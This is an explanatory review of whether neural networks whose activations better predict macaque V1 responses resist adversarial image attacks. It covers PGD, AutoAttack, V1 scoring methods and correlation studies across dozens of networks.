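# Does similarity to primate visual cortex predict a neural network's vulnerability to adversarial attack?

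## V1, image-recognition networks and adversarial attacks

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cerebral cortex to process what the eyes see. Its cells respond to simple local structure, mainly edges and stripes, and send their output to areas that support object recognition. Artificial neural networks for image recognition also process an image in stages, and they now label photographs about as well as people do on standard tests. But they have a weakness that people do not seem to share, which is that anyone with access to a network's internals can compute a change to a photograph, too small for a person to notice, that makes the network assign the wrong label. Researchers call this an adversarial attack.

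In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues reported in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* that networks whose internal responses better explain recordings from macaque V1 also keep more of their accuracy under attack, with a correlation of 0.85 across 30 networks. The correlation alone does not show whether resemblance to V1 protects a network or only occurs alongside something else that does.

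### What V1 cells respond to

Each V1 cell responds to a small patch of the visual field, its receptive field. If an experimenter slowly rotates a grating of light and dark stripes inside that patch, the cell fires strongly near one orientation and weakly at others. The cell also prefers stripes of a certain width, which is measured by spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle (one degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length). A plot of the cell's response against spatial frequency is its tuning curve, which peaks at the cell's preferred frequency. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) point out in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* that relatively few cells in the part of macaque V1 that serves the centre of gaze prefer high frequencies.

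The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel distinguished two types of cell. A simple cell responds to a grating at a particular position. If the grating shifts by half a cycle, so that dark stripes fall where light ones were, the response disappears. A complex cell also has a preferred orientation and frequency, but it keeps responding as the grating shifts.

The classical model of simple and complex cells uses Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges. The model multiplies the filter with the image point by point and adds up the products. For a simple cell, it keeps the sum if it is positive and sets it to zero otherwise. For a complex cell, it combines the squared outputs of two filters whose stripes lie a quarter of a cycle apart, which removes the dependence on exact position. Real cells are also noisy, so the same image shown twice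 produces different numbers of spikes. In awake monkeys, the variance of the spike count is about equal to its mean.

### From image to activations

An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel is a list of 150,528 numbers. A convolutional network (CNN) slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across these numbers. At every position it multiplies the weights by the numbers they cover, sums the products and typically sets negative results to zero, which is the same arithmetic as in the model of a simple cell. The outputs form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. A layer has many filters and so produces many maps, whose numbers are the layer's activations. The next layer applies its own filters to these activations.

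In the networks that Dapello and colleagues modified, the first block consists of one such convolution, a rescaling of the values, a nonlinear step and a pooling step that merges neighbouring positions. It outputs a 56 × 56 grid of activations for each filter. The final layer gives one score for each class. ImageNet, the usual collection of photographs for this research, has 1,000 classes.

The network learns its filters during training, which starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Training can produce filters for any pattern that helps separate the classes, whether or not a primate brain uses it. Researchers therefore have to measure how closely a layer's activations resemble V1, which they do by using the activations to predict the recorded responses of V1 cells to the same images.

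### Perturbations and their size

Training changes the weights to lower the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. For an image x with correct label y and a network with weights θ, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss and ε the size limit. The loss stands in for the attacker's real aim, misclassification, because it varies smoothly with the pixels. Whether the label is right or wrong flips all at once and gives no hint of which way to move.

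The size ‖δ‖ can mean several things. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Take an image of only four values, each between 0 and 1, and two ways of changing it:

| Changes to the four values | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
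| 0.03, 0, 0, 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

An L∞ limit of 0.02 allows only the spread-out change, an L1 limit of 0.04 allows only the concentrated one, and an L2 limit of 0.03 allows both. A network can resist one kind of perturbation better than another, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and ε.

Image files usually store each colour value in 255 steps, so L∞ limits are written as fractions of 255. The common limit for ImageNet, 4/255, lets every value move by up to four steps. Dapello and colleagues used much smaller attacks for their correlation, with limits of 1/1020 in L∞ (a quarter of one step), 0.15 in L2 and 40 in L1. These three limits are not equivalent, since moving all 150,528 values by 1/1020 gives an L2 norm of about 0.38 and an L1 norm of about 148, both well over the limits for those norms.

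### Projected gradient descent

Most of the results on V1 and robustness are based on projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system. Few real attackers have that knowledge, but assuming it tests a network against the worst case.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of PGD under an L∞ limit as

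xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

In words:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the size limit around it.
2. Run the current image xₜ through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value (∇ₓ). Its sign gives the direction, up or down, in which a small change to that value raises the loss.
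4. Move every value by a small step α in that direction.
5. Project (Π): if a value now lies further than ε from its original, set it back to the nearest permitted value.
6. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then check which class the network gives.

If a pixel value starts at 0.500, with a limit of ε = 0.020 and a step size of α = 0.008, three upward steps take it to 0.508, 0.516 and 0.524, and the projection returns the last value to 0.520. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step takes it to 0.512. Under an L2 limit, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

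PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, since the loss can have many separate peaks within the limit. Mądry and colleagues tested this on small images by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around the same image. The runs ended at different peaks, but the peaks had very similar heights, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) likewise describes PGD as the strongest attack of that class. Even so, a network's adversarial accuracy, the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack, is only an upper bound on its accuracy against the worst perturbations, because a failed attack does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists.

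### Adversarial training, gradient masking and AutoAttack

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. For each batch of images, it runs an attack such as PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as finding the weights that minimise the maximum loss any permitted perturbation can cause.

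Adversarial training partly protects networks against attack. An early leaderboard on RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, with results up to 2020, covers CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Under attacks with an L∞ limit of 8/255, a conventionally trained network's accuracy falls from 94.78% to 0.00%. The adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues has a lower accuracy without attack, 87.14%, but falls only to 44.04%.

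Other defences only appear to work. They may include a component that makes the gradients vanish or fills them with noise, which leaves PGD without a useful direction to follow. PGD then fails, even though just as many harmful perturbations exist as before. This is called gradient masking, and the high adversarial accuracy it produces drops sharply under a different attack. NIST describes a history of published defences that did well against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones.

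AutoAttack, the usual safeguard, combines four attacks, which Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) list in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* as APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB and Square Attack. The two APGD attacks are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically and differ from each other in their loss function. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so masked gradients do not stop it. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench.

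AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. A later RobustBench leaderboard lists one CIFAR-10 network at 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but gives 73.10% as the best known estimate. The lower figure comes from running APGD with a differentiable approximation in place of a component the designers had added.

### How vulnerable classifiers still are

Defended networks have improved a good deal since 2017 but are still easy to fool. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 30 robust ImageNet networks in the RobustBench catalogue. They average 73.12% accuracy on unmodified images and 46.69% under AutoAttack at 4/255, where the best network reaches 62.12%. They are also less accurate on unmodified images than conventionally trained networks of the same architecture, by 8.52 points on average. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and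 colleagues, 2026) reports a similar range of accuracy under attack for four strong robust classifiers, from 42.2% to 62.3%.

All of these networks had adversarial training. The usual limits on perturbation size allow attacks that are too strong to reveal any differences between networks without it, so a study comparing such networks has to use weak attacks, as Dapello and colleagues did. Hoak and colleagues attacked 118 networks at 1/255 and below for this reason, noting that evaluations typically aim to reduce a network's accuracy to 0%.

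### Why anyone expected a link with V1

People can still recognize what is in a photograph after an adversarial perturbation. Kong and colleagues and Dapello and colleagues both take this as a sign that people and networks rely on different image features. Networks learn to use whatever patterns help separate the classes, including faint ones that a tiny perturbation can create or erase. If primate vision makes no use of such patterns, a network with more primate-like features should be harder to attack. V1 is a natural place to look for these features because it is close to the input. A perturbation that barely changes V1's responses has little effect on the areas that depend on them.

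The argument has a gap because people have faced a milder test than the one networks fail. An attacker computes a perturbation from the gradients of a particular network, but nobody can compute the gradients of a person's visual system, so people have only seen perturbations designed for something else. It is hard to say how much milder this makes the test. Perturbations made for one network often fool another, so we still need to explain why they don't affect people.

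Robustness alone also does not make a network classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed sharply, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. They then tested 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the images. Their choices matched a participant's 67.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 81.3% between participants. These judgements concern whole objects and are made far downstream of V1, so the networks could in principle match V1 well and still diverge from people at later stages.

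### Three claims

A correlation between V1 similarity and robustness can support three claims, and they call for different evidence.

The predictive claim is that networks with higher V1 scores tend to have higher adversarial accuracy. Researchers can test it by measuring both on many networks, without explaining why the two would be correlated. The claim may hold for one set of networks or attack strength and fail for another.

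To test whether making a network more like V1 makes it more robust, researchers need to build V1-like filters into the network or train it to match V1 recordings. They can then check whether its adversarial accuracy rises more than it does after a comparable change unrelated to V1. Finding that adversarial training raises a network's V1 score cannot settle the question, because robustness may cause the similarity.

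The common-cause claim is that some other property produces both similarity to V1 and robustness. Kong and colleagues suggest that this property is weaker encoding of fine detail. A network that largely ignores high spatial frequencies would resemble V1, where few cells prefer them, and would also give an attacker less fine detail to exploit. On this account the correlation is real, but a network could become more robust without resembling V1 in any other way, and resembling V1 in other ways would not make it more robust.

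## How explained variance in V1 is measured

For each V1 neuron, researchers fit a linear model that predicts the neuron's responses from a network's activations. They fit it on some of the images that the monkey saw and test it on the rest. The score is high if the predicted responses to the test images rise and fall with the recorded ones.

### The recordings and the choice of layer

Dapello and colleagues used recordings that Freeman, Ziemba and others had made to compare V1 with V2, the next visual area. The data contain the responses of 102 single neurons in macaque V1 to 450 images, a mixture of noise and naturalistic textures (patterns like those of bark or gravel). Each image spanned 4 degrees of the visual field and appeared 20 times, for 100 milliseconds each time. Averaging a neuron's response over the 20 presentations gives one number per image, or 450 numbers per neuron.

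The researchers show the network the same 450 images and record each layer's activations. No layer is designated as the network's V1, so they have to test several. Dapello and colleagues used 135 of the images to choose the layer that best predicted the neurons' responses, then calculated the final score on the other 315. Using the same images for both steps would inflate the score, because the best of many layers usually leads partly by chance. Kong and colleagues instead report each network's highest score across its layers, but they had far more images, which reduces the effect of chance.

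The layer that best predicts V1 responses is usually not the first. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) tested all 16 convolutional layers of VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet. The first layer explained 31% of the variance that a model could in principle explain. This rose to 51.6% at the fifth layer, then fell steadily. V1 is the third stage of visual processing, after the retina and a relay in the thalamus, so a match a few layers into the network is plausible.

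### Fitting the linear map

A first block with 64 filters and a 56 × 56 grid produces 200,704 activations per image. A linear formula for predicting one neuron's response would need a weight for each activation, but there are fewer than 300 images to fit it on. Many different sets of weights would reproduce the recorded responses exactly, and most would predict responses to new images poorly.

Partial least squares regression (PLS) gets around this by compressing the activations into a few weighted sums, or components, that vary along with the neuron's response. Let X be a table with one row per image and one column per activation, and let y be the neuron's responses to the same images. After subtracting the mean from each column and from y, the method works as follows:

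1. Give each activation a weight proportional to its covariance with the response, w = Xᵀy, and scale w to length 1.
2. Compute the component t = Xw, which is one number per image.
3. Fit the response to this component with ordinary regression, which gives a coefficient b.
4. Subtract from X and y the part that t accounts for, and repeat from step 1 on what remains.

Dapello and colleagues use 25 components. The prediction is ŷ = ȳ + b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + … + b₂₅t₂₅, where ȳ is the mean response. Each component is a weighted sum of activations, so the prediction is still linear in the activations.

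Principal component analysis also compresses a large table, but it keeps the weighted sums with the most variance, whether or not they are related to the neuron's responses. Kong and colleagues first reduce each layer to 1,000 principal components, calculated from ImageNet photographs, and then run PLS with 25 components on those.

Dapello and colleagues test the fit by dividing the images into ten parts, fitting the map on nine and predicting the neural responses to the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been the test set once.

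### From predictions to a score

The comparison starts from the correlation between the recorded responses yᵢ and the predictions ŷᵢ on held-out images:

r = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)(ŷᵢ − m) / √( Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² · Σ(ŷᵢ − m)² ),

where ȳ is the mean recorded response and m the mean prediction. Its square, r², is the share of the neuron's variance that the predictions explain.

No model can reach r² = 1 on real recordings, because part of the variance is noise. To estimate how much, researchers split the repeated presentations into two halves, average each half and correlate the two sets of averages across images. This correlation, h, understates the reliability of the full average, which draws on twice as many presentations. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for that:

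ρ = 2h / (1 + h).

Dividing by the reliability ρ gives the two scores that appear in this literature:

V1 explained variance = r² / ρ

V1 predictivity = r / √ρ

Dapello and colleagues report the first, describing it as explained variance normalised by the neuron's internal consistency. Kong and colleagues report the second.

Take an invented neuron and five held-out images, with responses in spikes per second:

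| Image | Recorded | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 60 |
| E | 100 | 80 |

Both columns have a mean of 60. The products of the deviations add up to 1,000, and the squared deviations add up to 4,000 for the recorded responses and 1,000 for the predictions. So r = 1,000 / √(4,000 × 1,000) = 0.5, and r² = 0.25. If the two halves of the recordings correlate at h = 0.6, the reliability is ρ = 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75. The V1 explained variance is then 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33, and the V1 predictivity is 0.5 / √0.75 = 0.58.

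Both numbers describe the same fit, since 0.58 squared is 0.33. For equally good predictions, a paper that reports predictivity will therefore show higher figures than one that reports explained variance.

The correction can be large. The median reliability in the recordings that Kong and colleagues used is 0.428, so the same r of 0.5 would give an explained variance of 0.58 and a predictivity of 0.76. For any one neuron, the correction divides every network's score by the same number, so it treats all networks alike. But it gives unreliable neurons more influence on an average across neurons, and any error in estimating their reliability carries over into the score.

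Cadena and colleagues use a third formula, the fraction of explainable variance explained:

FEV = 1 − (mean squared error − σ²) / (Var(y) − σ²),

where σ² is the variance due to noise. In the example, the mean squared error is 600 and the variance of the recorded responses is 800. A reliability of 0.75 means that a quarter of this variance, 200, is noise. The result is 1 − 400/600 = 0.33, as before. The two measures agree here because the predictions have the right scale. Doubling all five predictions would leave r at 0.5 but make the FEV negative.

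### A second set of recordings

Cadena and colleagues recorded from two awake macaques that kept their eyes on a small target. They started from 1,450 greyscale photographs and synthesised four textures from each, making 7,250 images in total. The textures ranged from near-noise to patterns that closely reproduced the photograph's statistics over a wide area. Each image covered 2 degrees of visual angle and appeared for 60 milliseconds, with no gap between images. The short duration allowed more images per session, but each image appeared only one to four times.

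The group isolated 262 neurons in the sessions with enough repeats and kept the 166 for which the image accounted for at least 15% of the variance in single responses. Among these, the image accounted for an average of only 28.5%. The scores therefore describe the V1 neurons that respond consistently to such images, and these neurons may differ from the rest in other ways too. Kong and colleagues used the same 166 neurons and the 6,250 images that were shown at least twice for each neuron.

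| | Dapello and colleagues | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Freeman, Ziemba and others | Cadena and colleagues |
| Neurons | 102 | 166 |
| Images | 450 textures and noise images | 6,250 photographs and synthesised textures |
| Presentations per image | 20 | 2 to 4 |
| Testing | ten-part cross-validation on 315 images | 20 random splits, 25% of images held out |
| Assumed field of view | 8 degrees | 6.4 degrees |
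| Score | V1 explained variance | V1 predictivity |

The set of 450 images, each shown twenty times, gives a much cleaner average response per image than the set whose images were each shown two to four times. But it samples far less of what V1 can respond to, and it contains no photographs of objects. A result that holds on both sets is unlikely to come from the peculiarities of either.

### Brain-Score

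Scores may not be comparable when each group writes its own scoring code. Schrimpf (2020) argued for collecting experiments from many laboratories into shared suites of tests, or benchmarks, and presented Brain-Score, a public platform for models of primate vision, as an example. According to the platform's documentation (*Benchmarks*), each benchmark runs an experiment on the model, compares the measurements with data from primates and divides the result by a ceiling estimated from the data. Any network can be tested if its developers give it a standard interface.

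One of these benchmarks uses the Freeman and Ziemba recordings. The *brainscore vision* page of Brain Encoding Response Generator, a tool for generating simulated brain responses, lists the public V1 version with 102 neurons and a PLS map. Developers can run only the public benchmarks on their own machines and must submit their model through Brain-Score's website to get a score on the full set.

Designers can also tailor a network to a public score. *Improving Neural Predictivity in the Visual Cortex with Gated Recurrent Connections* (2022) describes a network whose designers chose their image distortions and other training methods with Brain-Score's tests in mind, including those for V1 and V2. This is a reasonable way to build a better model of V1, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of general similarity. Dapello and colleagues largely avoided this problem by testing publicly available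 networks that other groups had trained to recognise objects.

A Stanford CS375 lecture presents a similar pipeline with several comparison methods to choose from. It also presents a newer macaque dataset that covers V1 and two later areas, with 22,248 images and two monkeys.

### What a linear map can hide

Comparing a network with a brain requires a mapping between them, because no unit in the network corresponds to a particular recorded cell. Even two monkeys don't have matching cells. But a flexible mapping makes it easier for a network to score well.

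Suppose one layer contains 200 filters like those of V1, and another layer contains the same 200 plus 200 more that respond to fine patterns that V1 does not respond to. The regression can give the extra filters weights close to zero, so the two layers could have nearly the same V1 score. The later stages of the second network can still use the extra filters to classify images, so an attacker can exploit them. The standard score would not reflect this difference because it measures only how well activations predict neurons, not the reverse.

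The fitting method also matters a great deal. When Cadena and colleagues fitted their best VGG-19 layer without any penalty on the weights, it explained 33% of the explainable variance, compared with 52% when penalties favoured a small number of nonzero weights, close together. That 19-point difference is larger than the six-point difference between the best layer (51.6%) and a classical model made of Gabor filters (45.6%). Kong and colleagues checked their results by replacing PLS with ridge regression, which keeps all the inputs but penalises large weights, and still found the link between V1 predictivity and robustness.

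Scoring a network both with and without fitted weights can separate the network's contribution from that of the fit. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* does this for human inferior temporal cortex, which is much further along the visual pathway than V1, and compares trained networks with untrained ones.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct recent case that scores of this kind miss something. It compares 47 image and video networks with fMRI scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. Each network is scored by linear prediction and by representational similarity analysis, which uses no fitted weights. The second method measures how different the responses to each pair of videos are, in the network and in the brain region, and correlates the two sets of differences.

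Networks with very different designs and training scored about equally. Höfling and colleagues count a network as equivalent to the best one if its average score falls within the 95% confidence interval of the best network's score, and most brain regions had several such networks. On linear prediction, the top networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did, which leaves little room for the test to separate good networks from better ones.

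Their proposed remedy uses the relations between regions. One person's V1 predicts another person's V1 well, nearby areas less well and distant areas poorly. They call the set of scores for all regions an alignment pattern, and these patterns are very similar from person to person. A network layer that resembles V1 should produce the same pattern. It should predict V1 better than it predicts higher areas, which respond to more complex features. No network matched the human patterns as closely as people's patterns matched each other. V-JEPA 2, a family of video models with the highest scores overall, did badly on this test for most regions.

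These results do not transfer directly to the recordings used in the robustness studies. An fMRI signal pools the activity of many neurons, and none of the 47 networks was adversarially trained, although Dapello and colleagues found that such networks explain the most V1 variance. Still, the criticism applies to how researchers interpret any regression score. Höfling and colleagues distinguish a tool, which only has to predict neural responses, from a model, which should compute them in a similar way to the brain. They accept that conventional scores may be enough to identify good tools.

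Schrimpf argued that many benchmarks together constrain models in a way no single experiment could, not that a single regression score proves similarity. On that view, the pattern across regions is one more test to add. A study that relies on a single V1 score cannot use this argument to defend it. The study can still support the claim that the score predicts robustness, which only requires the score to be repeatable and to correlate with robustness. To claim that resemblance to V1 protects a network, researchers also need evidence that the score measures resemblance.

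*Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, a conference abstract, gives another sign that prediction accuracy distinguishes poorly between models. It compares encoding models, each of which combines a network with a fitted map to brain responses. Normalised variance across the models was only 0.002 for prediction accuracy, but 0.025 for sensitivity to adversarial perturbations.

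### The variance that remains unexplained

Nearly all the networks that Dapello and colleagues tested in 2020 explained less than 40% of the variance in V1 responses. The score corrects for noise, so these networks failed to predict most of the variation that the images caused in the neurons' responses. Cadena and colleagues similarly concluded that their best models missed almost half of the explainable variance.

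Höfling and colleagues point out that low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, because there are more ways to match a brain poorly than to match it well. Two networks that each explain 30% of the variance may capture different aspects of V1, and a third that explains 35% is not necessarily better at capturing both.

Rankings at this level can also change with the details of a model. VGG-19 did better than the Gabor filters on the recordings by Cadena and colleagues. On the Freeman and Ziemba recordings, however, a bank of Gabor filters built by Dapello and colleagues explained 37.5% of the variance, more than any conventionally trained network they tested. They drew the filters' sizes, orientations and frequencies from published measurements of V1 cells. With the filter settings used by Cadena and colleagues, Gabor filters explained 29.6% of the variance in the same recordings.

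### Field of view

An image shown to a monkey spans a certain number of degrees of visual angle, but a network receives only pixels, so researchers must decide how many degrees the network's input covers. Dapello and colleagues assume 8 degrees, or 28 pixels per degree for an input 224 pixels wide. Kong and colleagues follow Cadena and colleagues in assuming 6.4 degrees, or 35 pixels per degree. A filter that responds most strongly to stripes repeating every 10 pixels has a preferred frequency of 2.8 cycles per degree under the first assumption and 3.5 under the second. The choice affects how well the network's preferred frequencies appear to match those of V1.

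The field of view assumed for the network also changes how much of the input the test image fills. At 8 degrees, a 4-degree image fills a quarter of the input area. Kong and colleagues cropped their images to the center, shrank them to 40 × 40 pixels and padded them with zeros to the usual input size. In a network with a 224 × 224 pixel input, the image then covers about 3% of the input, whereas the photographs used to train the network filled all of it.

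Cadena and colleagues tested the effect by rescaling the images so that the full input of VGG-19 corresponded to 4.25, 6.4 or 9.55 degrees. As the scale changed, the best score shifted towards layers with receptive fields of about the right size. The highest score came at 6.4 degrees, although an earlier layer did almost as well at 9.55. That supports their choice for VGG-19, but other networks have different receptive fields, so a single field of view may suit some better than others.

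### Unperturbed test images

Neither set of recordings contains adversarial images. The map is fitted and tested on pictures that clearly differ from one another, whereas an adversarial image may differ from its original by less than one step per colour value. Even if the map scores well on held-out textures, its predictions may be unstable under such small changes, so explained variance on perturbed images must be measured separately.

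The conference abstract on encoding models suggests that their predictions are unstable. In every model compared, perturbations of up to 3/255 often changed the predicted brain responses dramatically. Training for adversarial robustness made the models more resistant but less accurate on brain data, whereas Kong and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks predicted V1 better.

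## The correlations found across networks

To test whether V1 similarity predicts vulnerability, researchers measure each network's V1 score on unperturbed images and its accuracy under attack, then correlate the two across networks. Each data point is one network, so even the largest sample has fewer than 150 points. In this section, r is the correlation between these two measures, and r² is the share of the variance in adversarial accuracy that the V1 scores account for. The r in the formulas for the V1 score instead compared predicted and recorded responses to a set of images.

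### Thirty networks under weak attacks

Dapello and colleagues tested 30 publicly available networks trained on ImageNet. The networks ranged from AlexNet, an early design with eight layers, to much deeper designs such as ResNet and DenseNet, and included compact ones such as SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet. Three, all with the 50-layer ResNet50 design, had undergone adversarial training, two under L∞ limits of 4/255 and 8/255 and one under an L2 limit of 3.

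The V1 scores come from the Freeman and Ziemba recordings. The robustness score is each network's average accuracy under three weak PGD attacks, with perturbation limits of 1/1020 in L∞, 0.15 in L2 and 40 in L1.

| Comparison | Networks | r | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 30 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on unmodified images | 30 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy under attack, without the adversarially trained networks | 27 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
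| Accuracy under attacks four times as large | 30 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

A network that classifies unmodified images well might score higher under a weak attack without being more robust. To check for this, the researchers divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on unmodified images, and the correlation rose to 0.94. Their results for ResNet50 suggest why. With conventional training, it classifies 75.6% of unmodified images correctly, but only 16.4% under a panel of attacks that includes both the weak limits and larger ones. With adversarial training at 4/255, the figures are 62.4% and 52.3%. The network therefore keeps 84% of its accuracy with adversarial training, compared with 22% under conventional training. The raw accuracies under attack understate this difference because the adversarially trained network is less accurate on unmodified images.

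The three adversarially trained networks lost hardly any accuracy to the weak attacks and explained more V1 variance than any other network. Three points that far from the rest can raise a correlation considerably. Without them, r is 0.73, so the correlation also holds among networks without adversarial training, although V1 scores then account for about half of the variance in robustness instead of almost three quarters.

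These correlations are imprecise because they come from so few networks. If the networks were independent samples, the 95% confidence intervals would be 0.71 to 0.93 for all 30 networks and 0.48 to 0.87 for the 27. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because several networks are versions of the same design.

The correlation of 0.82 for larger attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. At four times the original limits, the 27 networks without adversarial training lose so much accuracy that they differ much less from one another, so the correlation must come mostly from the gap between them and the three adversarially trained networks. This gap is less informative than a gradual relationship would be, because the two groups differ in more than their V1 scores.

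### Other neurons, similar networks

Kong and colleagues compared 40 networks using the recordings by Cadena and colleagues, which cover a different set of 166 neurons and far more images. Adversarial accuracy correlated with V1 predictivity at R = 0.772 using partial least squares and 0.696 using ridge regression, so V1 predictivity accounts for 60% and 48% of the variance in adversarial accuracy, respectively. The confidence interval for 0.772, calculated as before, runs from 0.61 to 0.87. It overlaps considerably with the interval for the 30 networks from 2020, so the lower correlation here is not evidence that the link is weaker in these neurons.

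The attack was again PGD with the same three size limits. Kong and colleagues ran it for 20 steps, each a tenth of the size limit, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Both studies also tested many of the same or closely related networks, including AlexNet, VGG, ResNet, DenseNet, SqueezeNet, ShuffleNet and MnasNet. The second study therefore mainly shows that the correlation holds with different neurons and images.

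Fourteen of the 40 networks had training meant to make them robust. The earlier study had at least four such networks among its 30, three of them adversarially trained. Most had ordinary adversarial training, but Kong and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks with three other methods:

- TRADES penalises a network for changing its output probabilities when an attack perturbs the image.
- Input gradient regularisation penalises steep changes in the loss as the pixels change, without training on the perturbed images that an attack produces.
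- "Free" adversarial training saves computation by reusing the gradients from each weight update to build the next perturbation.

This variety makes the correlation less likely to depend on one training recipe. However, because robust networks make up a third of the sample, the gap between them and the others has more influence on the result. The figure of 0.772 covers both groups, so it is not comparable with the 0.73 that Dapello and colleagues found among networks without adversarial training.

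*Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks* (2023) also links robustness to similarity with V1. It examines how networks respond to successive frames of a film, which trace a curved path through the space of pixel values. The visual system appears to straighten this path. In the layers that best fitted V1, adversarially trained and noise-robust networks straightened it by about 10 degrees, close to the estimate for macaque V1. They also explained more V1 variance than non-robust networks. This advantage did not extend to the higher visual areas, where their fit declined. The paper attributes part of the decline to their lower accuracy at recognising objects, which is known to affect how well a network fits those areas.

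*Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) uses recordings of 103 neurons in V2, the area next to V1, from the Freeman and Ziemba data. An AlexNet with adversarial training and the paper's own V2 model predicted the most V1-like subset of these neurons significantly better than every other model, including a baseline model of V1. The link therefore extends beyond the 102 V1 neurons of the 2020 study, though both studies used the same kinds of image.

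### A larger test with AutoAttack

Hoak and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with more networks and a stronger attack. Of the 434 networks with recorded scores on Brain-Score, 240 were available to download. They removed 89 that were incompatible with ImageNet or that they could not test because of gradient masking, then seven more that contain a built-in model of V1, leaving 144. Most of these are convolutional networks, but some are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process each patch using information from all the others.

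Hoak and colleagues used AutoAttack instead of PGD, with L∞ limits of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. The smallest limit equals the 1/1020 used in the earlier studies, and the largest is four times that, as in the stronger attack by Dapello and colleagues. Perturbation size therefore cannot explain why Hoak and colleagues found a much weaker link.

The study grouped 105 Brain-Score benchmarks into three classes and averaged the scores within each. Neural benchmarks compare a network with brain recordings, and behavioural benchmarks compare its choices with people's. Engineering benchmarks measure performance on tasks such as recognising distorted images. The table gives the share of the variance in adversarial accuracy that each average explains.

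| Average score | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The neural figures correspond to correlations of about 0.31, 0.20 and 0.17, and the last is not statistically significant. The published p-values fit a sample of roughly 115 networks better than one of 144, so some networks may be missing from this comparison. Either way, the average neural score predicts robustness poorly.

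In an earlier version of the study, with 118 networks and 106 benchmarks, Hoak and colleagues found that the neural average explained at most 13% of the variance, and the link was significant at all three attack sizes. The behavioural and engineering averages explained at most 7.1% and 27%. All three maximums fell when networks were added, though the neural average was a weak predictor in both versions.

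### Why an average and a single V1 benchmark can disagree

The earlier version also reports strong positive correlations for some neural benchmarks, including the Freeman and Ziemba V1 and V2 benchmarks, which seems to contradict its low averages. The V1 benchmark scores a network in much the same way as Dapello and colleagues did.

Hoak and colleagues suspected that averaging hides the benchmarks that do predict robustness, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose an average combines k benchmarks, each rescaled to have the same spread across networks. Let r̄ be the mean of their correlations with robustness, and c the mean correlation between pairs of benchmarks. The average then correlates with robustness at

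r̄ / √( (1 + (k − 1)c) / k ).

In a hypothetical set of ten benchmarks, one correlates with robustness at 0.6, five at 0.1 and four at −0.1, so the mean correlation, r̄, is 0.07. If the mean correlation between benchmarks, c, is 0.1, their average score correlates with robustness at 0.07 / 0.44 = 0.16. The first benchmark alone accounts for 36% of the variance in robustness, while the average score accounts for less than 3%.

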